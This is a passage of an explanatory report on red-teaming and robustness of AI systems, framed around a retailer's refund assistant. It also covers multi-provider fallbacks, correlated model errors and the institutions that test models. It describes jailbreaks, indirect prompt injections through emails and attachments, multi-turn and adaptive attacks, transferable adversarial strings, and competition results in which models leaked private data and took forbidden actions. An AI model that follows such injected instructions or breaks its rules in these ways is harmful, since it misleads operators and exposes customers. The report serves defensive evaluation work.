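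Other tests by AISI show that progress has been uneven. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Models that resisted biological requests were often much easier to break on other subjects, so the retailer shouldn't assume that a supplier with excellent biological safeguards has done much about refund fraud.

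The time to the first success is also a poor guide to how long the next attacker will need. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and then publishes it, anyone can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes it. The 10-minute result came from a known weakness of this kind.

### Crowds

A competition can draw on far more people than any institute employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and rules for the model to follow. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and their goals included making it leak private information and take forbidden actions.

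Red teamers made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly on all 44 target behaviours.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, which would worry the retailer most, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A retailer with a limited budget should probably examine the emails and attachments its assistant reads before spending much time on the chat window. It also can't expect to solve the problem by buying a more capable model, because AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on a standard science test and their resistance to the competition's attacks ($R^2$ = 0.097).

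AI judges graded the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts. This may have inflated the count slightly, because participants had a reason to appeal when the AI judge wrongly rejected a success but not when it wrongly accepted a failure.

### Programs

Automated red teaming is easy to repeat, so an operator can run it after every update. Some programs only replay a list of attacks, and others search for new ones. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. However, a program can find only the kinds of failure that its grader can detect. A human tester trying to steal a refund, by contrast, might notice that the assistant has just revealed another customer's address. Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Google both combine automated tests with human testers.

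In September 2026, Scale tested six models on a fixed list of 1,849 prompts about computer security, and it published the results in November. People wrote the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics, and a language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a violation if its purpose was to aid an attack and it was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight (its weights are free to download), produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

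These figures come from Scale, which sells red teaming and designed, ran and graded the test itself. The gap between 44% and 1% is still too wide to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 44% is only about two percentage points. Any ranking of the best two would be much less reliable, because each produced at most 18 violations and a few grading mistakes could reverse their order.

### Why the number of attempts matters

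An attack success rate means little unless it comes with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

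A system that resists 99% of attacks sounds secure, but somebody who tries a hundred times will probably get through.

The last row of the table uses the competition's success rate per attempt, which is 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). The organisers' headline rate is 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session could contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing one system's rate per session with another's rate per attempt could make the second look nearly four times as safe when they were equally easy to break.

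The finding that every model failed on every behaviour also partly reflects the number of attempts. Spread evenly, 1.8 million attempts come to about 1,860 for each combination of model and behaviour. Over that many attempts, a model that failed on average once in a thousand would have an 84% chance of failing at least once. But the models did far worse, with an average of 64 successful attacks per combination.

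The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%. These rates are higher than in the competition because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because attempts are rarely independent. Suppose two models each have an average failure rate of 1% over the same 100 harmful requests. In the first, each request gets through 1% of the time, so an attacker who tries each one 100 times will get answers to about 63 of them. In the second, one request always gets through and the other 99 never do, so the attacker will get an answer to only one, however many attempts he makes. Both models would score 1% on a test with one attempt per request, so testers need to repeat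 each request to tell them apart.

Operators can limit attempts too. If the retailer closes an account after five rejected claims, a thief with a 1% chance per claim has about a 5% chance of success per account. He will need about 20 accounts for each stolen refund. That may make a £10 refund not worth stealing, but it won't deter someone who is after a £900 laptop.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

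Scale's comparison gave each model one message at a time. In its November paper, Anthropic argues that such tests miss failures that develop gradually. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Each question may look harmless even when the whole conversation reveals the user's intent.

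Anthropic recommends using a second model to play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also criticises refusal rates as a measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on this measure, but it would fail people who need help.

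Testers who fail a model for one bad answer anywhere in a conversation need to state the conversation's length. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of being bad, a model will fail about 2.5% of five-reply conversations and 9.5% of 20-reply ones.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in single prompts with attacks spread over conversations, and found that models ranked differently on the two tests. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the study covered 15 closed models, with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations.

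Cisco reports that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% for single prompts to 24.68% for conversations. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Anthropic's Claude models had among the lowest rates for single prompts, at 2.19% to 3.64%, but 11.16% to 16.20% for conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate for conversations, at 7.89%.

Attackers have better odds in a conversation than with a single message, but part of the reason may be that a conversation contains more attempts. If ten independent prompts each had a 2.74% chance of success, at least one would succeed 24% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's rate in conversations. To show that gradual pressure works better than repeated attempts, testers would have to compare a ten-message conversation with ten separate messages. Operators should worry about both. A limit on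 attempts per account deals with repeated attempts, while gradual pressure requires a filter that reads the whole conversation.

Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a programming assistant that writes and runs code, but their own comparison uses only single prompts. It can identify models that fail easily, but a score below 1% does not mean that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

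### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks also becomes a less reliable test once the retailer has used it to improve the assistant. Suppose the retailer collects 1,000 attacks, finds that 300 of them work, and adjusts the assistant until only ten do. The success rate has fallen from 30% to 1%, but the retailer used the list to make the adjustments, much like a developer who trains a model on the questions in a test. Thieves can try attacks that are not on the list, and those may succeed more than 1% of the time.

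In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had used attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

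The Gray Swan competition may contain a small example of the same effect. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late and warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. One likely reason is that participants had already practised on other models for weeks. A model's rate therefore depends partly on how experienced its attackers are.

The organisers plan to release their test cases publicly and to run a private leaderboard, updated through further competitions. They hope this will stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on a related problem, which is that the choice of attack strategy can make a test of monitoring systems misleading.

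Fixed lists of attacks are still worth having, because rerunning them after an update takes little effort and any old attack that works again exposes a real fault. If none of them work, the retailer has learned only that those particular attacks no longer succeed.

### Attacking a service that people are using

Most red teams attack a copy of the system, because an attack on the live one could pay out real money or expose a real customer's address. But the copy may differ from the live service, and no staff are watching it. One compromise is to attack the live assistant from a few test accounts, with a cap on refunds and a manager who can stop the exercise. If the retailer doesn't tell its fraud team, it can also measure how long the team takes to notice. If the testers collect £2,000 over 40 false claims before anyone reacts, the retailer knows it has a problem with its monitoring as well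 as with the assistant.

Testing can cause harm, particularly when the system can act on the internet. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and strengthened the environments where it runs the rest.

A company can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws in its live service. A bounty brings in people with unusual ideas and can continue for as long as the service runs. The terms need to state which systems are in scope, what counts as a flaw, and how far a tester may go to prove one. The reward also has to compete with what the flaw is worth to an attacker. Because people report only their successes, a bounty produces a list of flaws but no reliable attack success rate.

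When outsiders find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the company privately, give it a set period (often 90 days) to release a fix, and then publish. This works less well for language models. A developer may block one version of an attack while many similar versions still work, and the same attack may also work on other companies' models, whose developers need to be told too. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the methods used for software flaws could help with AI safeguards.

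If someone finds a loophole in the retailer's refund instructions, the retailer can correct them the same day. If the flaw is in the model, the retailer has to tell the supplier and protect itself in the meantime, perhaps by having a person handle large refunds. It should publish an address for reports and make sure somebody reads them.

Researchers who test a service without an invitation take a legal risk. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards, so a company may close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind private companies, and security research may not include testing whether a chatbot treats customers with foreign names worse.

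*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow set rules. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A company can reduce that risk by requiring testers to stop once they have proved a flaw, keep no personal data and report promptly, and by checking its logs to see if they did.

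An update to the model can bring back an old flaw, and a new tool can create one that no earlier red team could have found. It makes sense to rerun the automated attacks after every update, and to bring back human red teamers when the assistant gains a new ability, such as issuing vouchers, or when thieves start using a new method.

### When nobody finds anything

Anthropic offered a reward for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found one that met the company's definition. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and one succeeded.

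The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the revised one may have been easier to break. But the second result would not have been surprising even if nothing had changed. If successes arrive at a steady average rate per hour of searching, the 3/*n* rule applies to hours as well as trials. No successes in 3,000 hours is consistent with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, which would produce an average of nearly four in 3,700 hours.

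Even that calculation is too optimistic for most red-team exercises, because it assumes that future attackers will be like the red team. A team of English-speaking security specialists may never try an attack that a Polish teenager thinks of within minutes. Real attackers may also have more time, and they can learn from one another.

The value of a clean result therefore depends on how good the search was. If outsiders who stand to win money find nothing in 3,000 hours, that is respectable evidence that a flaw is hard to find, whereas a clean result from an afternoon's work by the assistant's own developers shows almost nothing. The retailer could test its red team by planting known flaws in a copy of the assistant, as software testers have done for decades. If the team finds only four of ten planted flaws, finding no others is not very reassuring. If the team finds nine, the retailer can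 be more confident, but only about the kinds of flaws it thought to plant.

### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and a large number of research papers. It found that the exercises often had vague purposes and differed widely in what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what anyone did with the results. It concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

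They accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may be using it effectively in private. They also offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before and after an exercise. Scale's written scoring rules partly address the complaint about vagueness, at least for computer security.

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, argues that red teaming is not a safety benchmark and that the work of securing an AI system is never finished. On this view, critics are wrong to expect a score for comparing products, because the purpose is to find harms that existing tests don't measure. That is a good defence of the practice, but it also supports the critics' main point, since a company that treats red teaming this way can't cite it as proof that a product is safe.

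The best evidence that red teaming is useful is that developers fix what it finds. AISI's comparison offers some support for this, because systems from the companies that worked hardest to find and fix jailbreaks seem to have become harder to jailbreak. But those companies also added other safeguards over the same period, and nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of those safeguards from the effect of finding and fixing jailbreaks.

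The charge seems fair when a company announces only that experts have red-teamed its product. Customers can't tell how long the experts had, whether the filters were on, or whether the company fixed anything. It is also fair when the findings can't change a decision, as with expert testers' doubts about the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The retailer can avoid this by deciding in advance which findings would require it to stop a launch or switch off a live assistant, and by naming the person who has to do it.

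## Does using several AI providers make a service more robust?

If the retailer switches off its assistant, customers will still ask for refunds. A second supplier's model can handle these requests until the first model is fit to use again. It can also check the first model's decisions while both are running.

A second provider can serve as a fallback when the first is down, but using it as a cross-check requires both to be up. If each is down 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, a retailer that requires both models to check every refund will be unable to pay refunds about 1% of the time, about twice as often as with one provider. It would need a rule for those periods, such as letting one model approve small refunds alone.

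A second model is more useful for limiting the damage from failures than for measuring them, because when the two models disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right.

### How much downtime a fallback removes

A provider that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such providers fail independently, both will be down at the same time 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

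Suppliers can share causes of failure, however. Both might rent computers from the same cloud company, for example. Let $c$ be the share of time in which a shared cause stops both suppliers, and $q$ the share of the remaining time in which each is down through a fault of its own. Then

$$P(\text{both down}) = c + (1-c)\,q^2$$

If $c$ is 0.1% and $q$ is 0.4%, each supplier is still down about 0.5% of the time, but both are down together 0.1016% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. Separate faults account for only about eight minutes of that. A third supplier that depends on the same cloud company would remove most of those eight minutes but would not reduce the rest, which comes from the cloud company's own outages. The retailer would do better to ask its suppliers where their models run, though they may not tell it.

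Slow switching also adds downtime. If the first supplier has 20 outages a year and the retailer takes 15 minutes to notice each one and switch, the service is down for five hours a year even if the fallback never fails.

### An outage, an order and a contract

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (SpaceXAI's chatbot) all had faults at overlapping times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It fixed the error 34 minutes later, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16 a.m. Some of SpaceXAI's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. The company reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners".

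The companies reported raised error rates, which are more common than complete outages. If three suppliers each had a partial fault 2% of the time, independently of one another, all three faults would overlap for about four minutes a year by chance, so one longer overlap every few years would not be very surprising. Complete outages would coincide much less often. If each supplier were down 0.5% of the time, again independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year.

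The failures may also have had a partly shared cause. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as its fallback may therefore have depended on SpaceX for both. But nobody has shown that the Memphis outage caused Claude's problems, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

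Offering models from several companies did not protect Cursor, a programming tool, from disruption. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor blamed its disruption on the faults at Grok and Claude. Google's Gemini had only narrower problems that day, so falling back to Gemini would probably have worked for most customers.

A supplier can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer. According to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in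 real time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

Several cloud companies sold access to Fable 5, but using more than one of them would not have helped. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted by InfoCom, points out that a company with several cloud suppliers is still exposed to an order aimed at the model's maker. The simplest fallback was another Anthropic model, because the order did not cover those. A second American supplier would also have worked, but a broader order from the US government could have cut a British retailer off from every American supplier at once. An open-weight model on the retailer's own computers would be much harder to withdraw, though the retailer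 would have to run and secure it.

The third case was a commercial dispute. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. On 12 November, it extended access to the existing models instead. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a new agreement on 2 December, which keeps its models in the tool (now called Grok Build) and adds newer ones.

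Cursor's users therefore never lost the models they already had. But those who had built their work around OpenAI's models in Cursor spent more than three months unsure whether they would have to move. They had 76 days' notice of the original date, enough to test a replacement properly, whereas Fable 5's customers had no notice.

### Fallbacks that fail when needed

The figure of 13 minutes a year in the first calculation also depends on the fallback always working when its supplier is up. If the retailer set up the fallback two years ago and has not used it since, it might have a one in ten chance of failing. The retailer would then be without an assistant for about 0.05% of the time, or more than four hours a year.

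A fallback can stop working unnoticed when its supplier retires the model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to stop accepting API requests for several older models on that date, after six months' notice. OpenAI does not reroute the requests, so a program that still calls GPT-5 gets an error. A retailer that used GPT-5 every day would notice immediately, but one that kept it as a fallback might only find out during an outage.

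Switching models may take more than changing the model's name in the program. GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" setting for how much to reason, but two of the recommended replacements for related models do not offer it. Models from different companies differ much more. The retailer may need to rewrite the instructions and reconnect the payment tool, and wording that makes one model apply the refund policy strictly may make another refuse every refund request.

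Even the same model can behave differently after its provider restores it. Before Anthropic restored Fable 5, it retrained one of the filters that block dangerous requests. InfoCom reports that more than 99% of the time, the new filter blocks the technique that prompted the government's order, but that it also stops more legitimate programming work. When Fable 5 refuses a request, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June would need to test it again in July.

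The best protection is to use the fallback continuously. If the retailer sends 2% of its ordinary requests to the second supplier, an expired model name or broken payment connection will show up within hours, while the first supplier is still working. Staff can also include the second supplier's decisions in their regular checks. At a million requests a day, 2% is 20,000, which is plenty for those checks. A shop with 500 requests a week would send only ten, which is enough to show that the fallback runs but too few to show whether it decides well. Such a shop might be better off with a non-AI fallback, such as a form that queues refund requests for staff.

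### What a second opinion is worth

For a cross-check, the important quantity is how often both models are wrong on the same case. Suppose each makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. The covariance of the two errors is $P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2$, and the variance of each is $p(1-p)$. Since correlation is covariance divided by variance here,

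$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The models disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ if there are only two possible decisions, to pay or to refuse. With $p$ at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.75% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

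If the errors are independent, the cross-check leaves only one in 20 of the first model's errors undetected, but staff have to settle nearly one request in ten. At a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the first model's errors go undetected. Few disagreements may mean that both models are very good or that they make the same errors.

The retailer can estimate $\rho$ for its own work from the rate of disagreement, which a program can measure, and the error rate, which staff can estimate by checking a random sample. If the models disagree on 4.75% of requests and each is wrong on 5%, $\rho$ is 0.5. This estimate is rough because the error rate is uncertain. If staff find 19 errors in 380 cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%, which puts $\rho$ between about 0.2 and 0.7.

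### How often models make the same mistakes

Decades before language models, software engineers hoped to make systems more robust by combining separately written programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately. They ran every program on a million inputs and found that several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

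In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) attribute such results to programmers' shared habits, such as reading an ambiguous specification the same way. They ran a similar experiment in which 12 language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail six of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures. On average across the problems, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than this formula predicts. For unusual inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

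Voting still helped a little. An average program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all five programs, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. The sample left out problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, and most of the 12 models were small or old by the end of 2026. These exact figures are therefore unlikely to apply to the retailer's models.

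*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice exam question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. On HELM, the average over pairs of 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the average over pairs of 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

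These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas $\rho$ describes how often they are wrong together. A retailer needs both measures if a decision has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the models sort complaints into four types, each is wrong 5% of the time, and $\rho$ is 0.5. If they agree on 60% of their joint errors, about 1.6% of complaints will get the same wrong label from both, and comparing the answers will not reveal these errors.

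Buying from different companies reduces the overlap in errors only modestly. In the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

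*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different supplier names are weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base model or on each other's outputs, and use the same tests. It recommends measuring $\rho$ again whenever a model is updated. It also points out that models cannot correct a wrong specification. If the retailer's policy gives the returns period as 30 days when it should be 60, both models will refuse the same customers.

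### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Their measure takes the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ and subtracts the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

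$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two refund assistants that are each wrong 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of decisions if their errors were independent. If they instead agree on 95.25%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5. For two-way decisions by equally accurate models, $\kappa_p$ equals $\rho$ when calculated from their final decisions alone. The full measure also uses the probability that a model assigns to each answer.

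Errors in the tests might explain part of the trend. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all choose the same correct answer, and researchers will count it as a shared mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a set of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same option. That option could be a very tempting wrong answer, or the key could have a misprint. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained their result and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, but this check doesn't address faulty answer keys.

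Nogueira and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in programming, where stronger models tended to fail on different tests from other models. The programming and exam results are hard to compare because a program can fail a test in many ways, while an exam question has only a few wrong answers, and only the exam studies compared which wrong answer the models gave. It seems safest to assume that the correlation between models' errors depends on the task, and to measure it on real refund disputes.

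Similarity between models also matters when one grades another, as in the monitoring methods that use a second model to check decisions. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge can therefore still be biased towards a model from another family if the two make similar mistakes.

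### One very good model or several decent ones

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers often outvoted the right one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

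The result would have been very different if the models' errors had been independent. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. However, the comparison favors the best model, because the researchers identified it after marking the answers. A retailer would need a good test of its own to know which model to trust.

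Adding more models reduces errors only up to a limit, which *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) attributes to difficulty that all the models share. Suppose 2% of receipts fool every model, and each model also makes separate mistakes that bring its total error rate to 5%. A majority vote of three models lowers the error rate to about 2.3%. Fifteen models lower it to 2.0%, and a thousand would do no better, because the receipts that fool every model would remain. The shared cloud company limits the reduction in outages in the same way.

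Diversity can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote of three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But the quality of the models matters at least as much. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, votes of five programs by one model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for programs from a mix of models, even though the single-model groups gained much less from voting. One likely reason is that strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the first round of checks. The retailer should probably choose the most accurate model it can afford, then look for a second that is nearly as accurate and fails on different cases.

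### Attacks that work on more than one model

A service must withstand deliberate attacks as well as honest mistakes, because a thief can look for a forged receipt that fools both models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models without access to their weights. The attacks succeeded on up to 84% of requests to OpenAI's models of the time, but on only about 2% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 2. Meade and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), found that such strings often failed to transfer to other open models. The Gray Swan competition provides more recent evidence of transfer, since the successful attacks that its organisers reran worked some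 of the time on all 19 models they tried.

Attacks that fool one model therefore often fool another, but not reliably, and the effect depends on how the retailer uses the second model. If the second model cross-checks the first, a thief has to fool both. If each model accepts 10% of forged receipts and they fail independently, 1% of forgeries will get past both. If half of the forgeries that fool the first model also fool the second, 5% will. The retailer can measure this overlap by having its red team send every attack that fools the first model to the second.

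With a fallback, a thief has to fool only the model that is handling requests at the time. If the retailer switches automatically whenever the first model responds slowly, the thief may be able to force a switch to a weaker fallback by sending requests that make the first model time out. Using a second supplier also means that another company holds customers' data and that there is another set of passwords to steal. The retailer can reduce the risk of fraud by lowering the refund cap whenever the fallback takes over.

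The second model also needs its own tests, monitoring and red teaming. Checking both models' decisions equally well takes staff twice as long, and an update by either supplier may change how often both models are wrong on the same request. Running both models on every request roughly doubles the bill if their prices are similar. A retailer can avoid most of that cost by running the second model only on refunds above, say, £200, since an occasional mistake on a £10 refund probably costs less than the check.

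### When everyone uses the same model

If a shop's fraud-detection model wrongly rejects a customer, she can buy from another shop. But if every shop uses the same model, they may all refuse her. Researchers call this dependence of many institutions on one model algorithmic monoculture. They have studied it most in hiring, where an applicant may be unable to get an interview anywhere because every employer's software rejects her CV for the same reason.

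Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using 20 language models' ratings of real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were rejected by all of them. If all the employers use one model for the same job, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview.

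Some of those rejections may be deserved. Twenty perfectly accurate models would also all choose the same quarter of applicants, so a high rate of universal rejection is not by itself proof that anyone was treated unfairly. The harm comes from shared mistakes, because an applicant whom every model wrongly rejects cannot correct the error by applying elsewhere.

Monoculture also benefited some applicants. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. A shared model did not reduce the number of jobs, and the applicants it favoured received many offers, so those who were hired got jobs they liked better on average. Employers did worse because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of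 randomly chosen models.

The simulation is small, with 60 CVs and 30 job descriptions, and it left out everything an employer learns at an interview. It also shows why one company's use of two suppliers may do little to help the people it turns away. If every shop requires the same two models to approve a refund, a customer refused by one shop may be refused by the others too. Letting customers appeal to a person who can overrule both models is likely to help them more.

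### Financial regulators and concentration

Many banks and insurers depend on a few AI suppliers, and the firms' mistakes can spread through markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that reliance on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud computing and models could turn one supplier's failure into a problem for many institutions. It also warned that institutions using similar models and data might trade and lend in similar ways, which could make a market panic worse. The board said regulators lacked good data on how much financial firms used AI and for what.

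In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most frequently named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. The equivalent figure for cloud computing was 73%. These shares are based on how often firms named a supplier, so they don't measure how much a firm would suffer without it. A bank can manage for a day without a model that drafts emails, but it may not be able to manage without one that blocks fraudulent payments.

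A second AI provider protects a bank better if rival banks have not made the same backup plan. When a large provider fails, all its customers may switch to other providers within minutes, and the extra traffic could overload those providers. A bank can pay its second provider to reserve capacity, and it can rehearse the switch on a busy day. But a rehearsal by one bank does not test what would happen if fifty banks switched at once. Regulators could test that only by organising a joint exercise.

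## Who runs these checks, and with what access, money and independence?

The retailer can test, monitor and attack its own assistant, but it can't inspect the supplier's model or find out how well the supplier controls that model. It depends for this on measurement institutions, which test AI systems they did not build. Most are only a few years old, and most can test a leading model properly only if its developer agrees.

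| Institution | What it can see | What it publishes | Who pays | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Guidance; its model assessments stopped in June 2026 | US government, about $10 million a year | No |
| NIST's test division | Models that developers submit | Scores, but not the test data | US government | No |
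| AISI (UK) | Models before release, often with safeguards off, and some details of how the safeguards work | Its own reports, without the most sensitive details | UK government, roughly $80 million a year | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Public models, and others by agreement | Research and joint test results | Singapore's government | No |
| EU AI Office | Developers' documents and, if it demands access, their models | Whatever does not reveal trade secrets | EU budget | Yes |
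| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Whatever its members can see and share | Joint test results and agreed practices | Its member governments | No |
| METR | Anything from the public product to a company's internal systems, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Donors | No |
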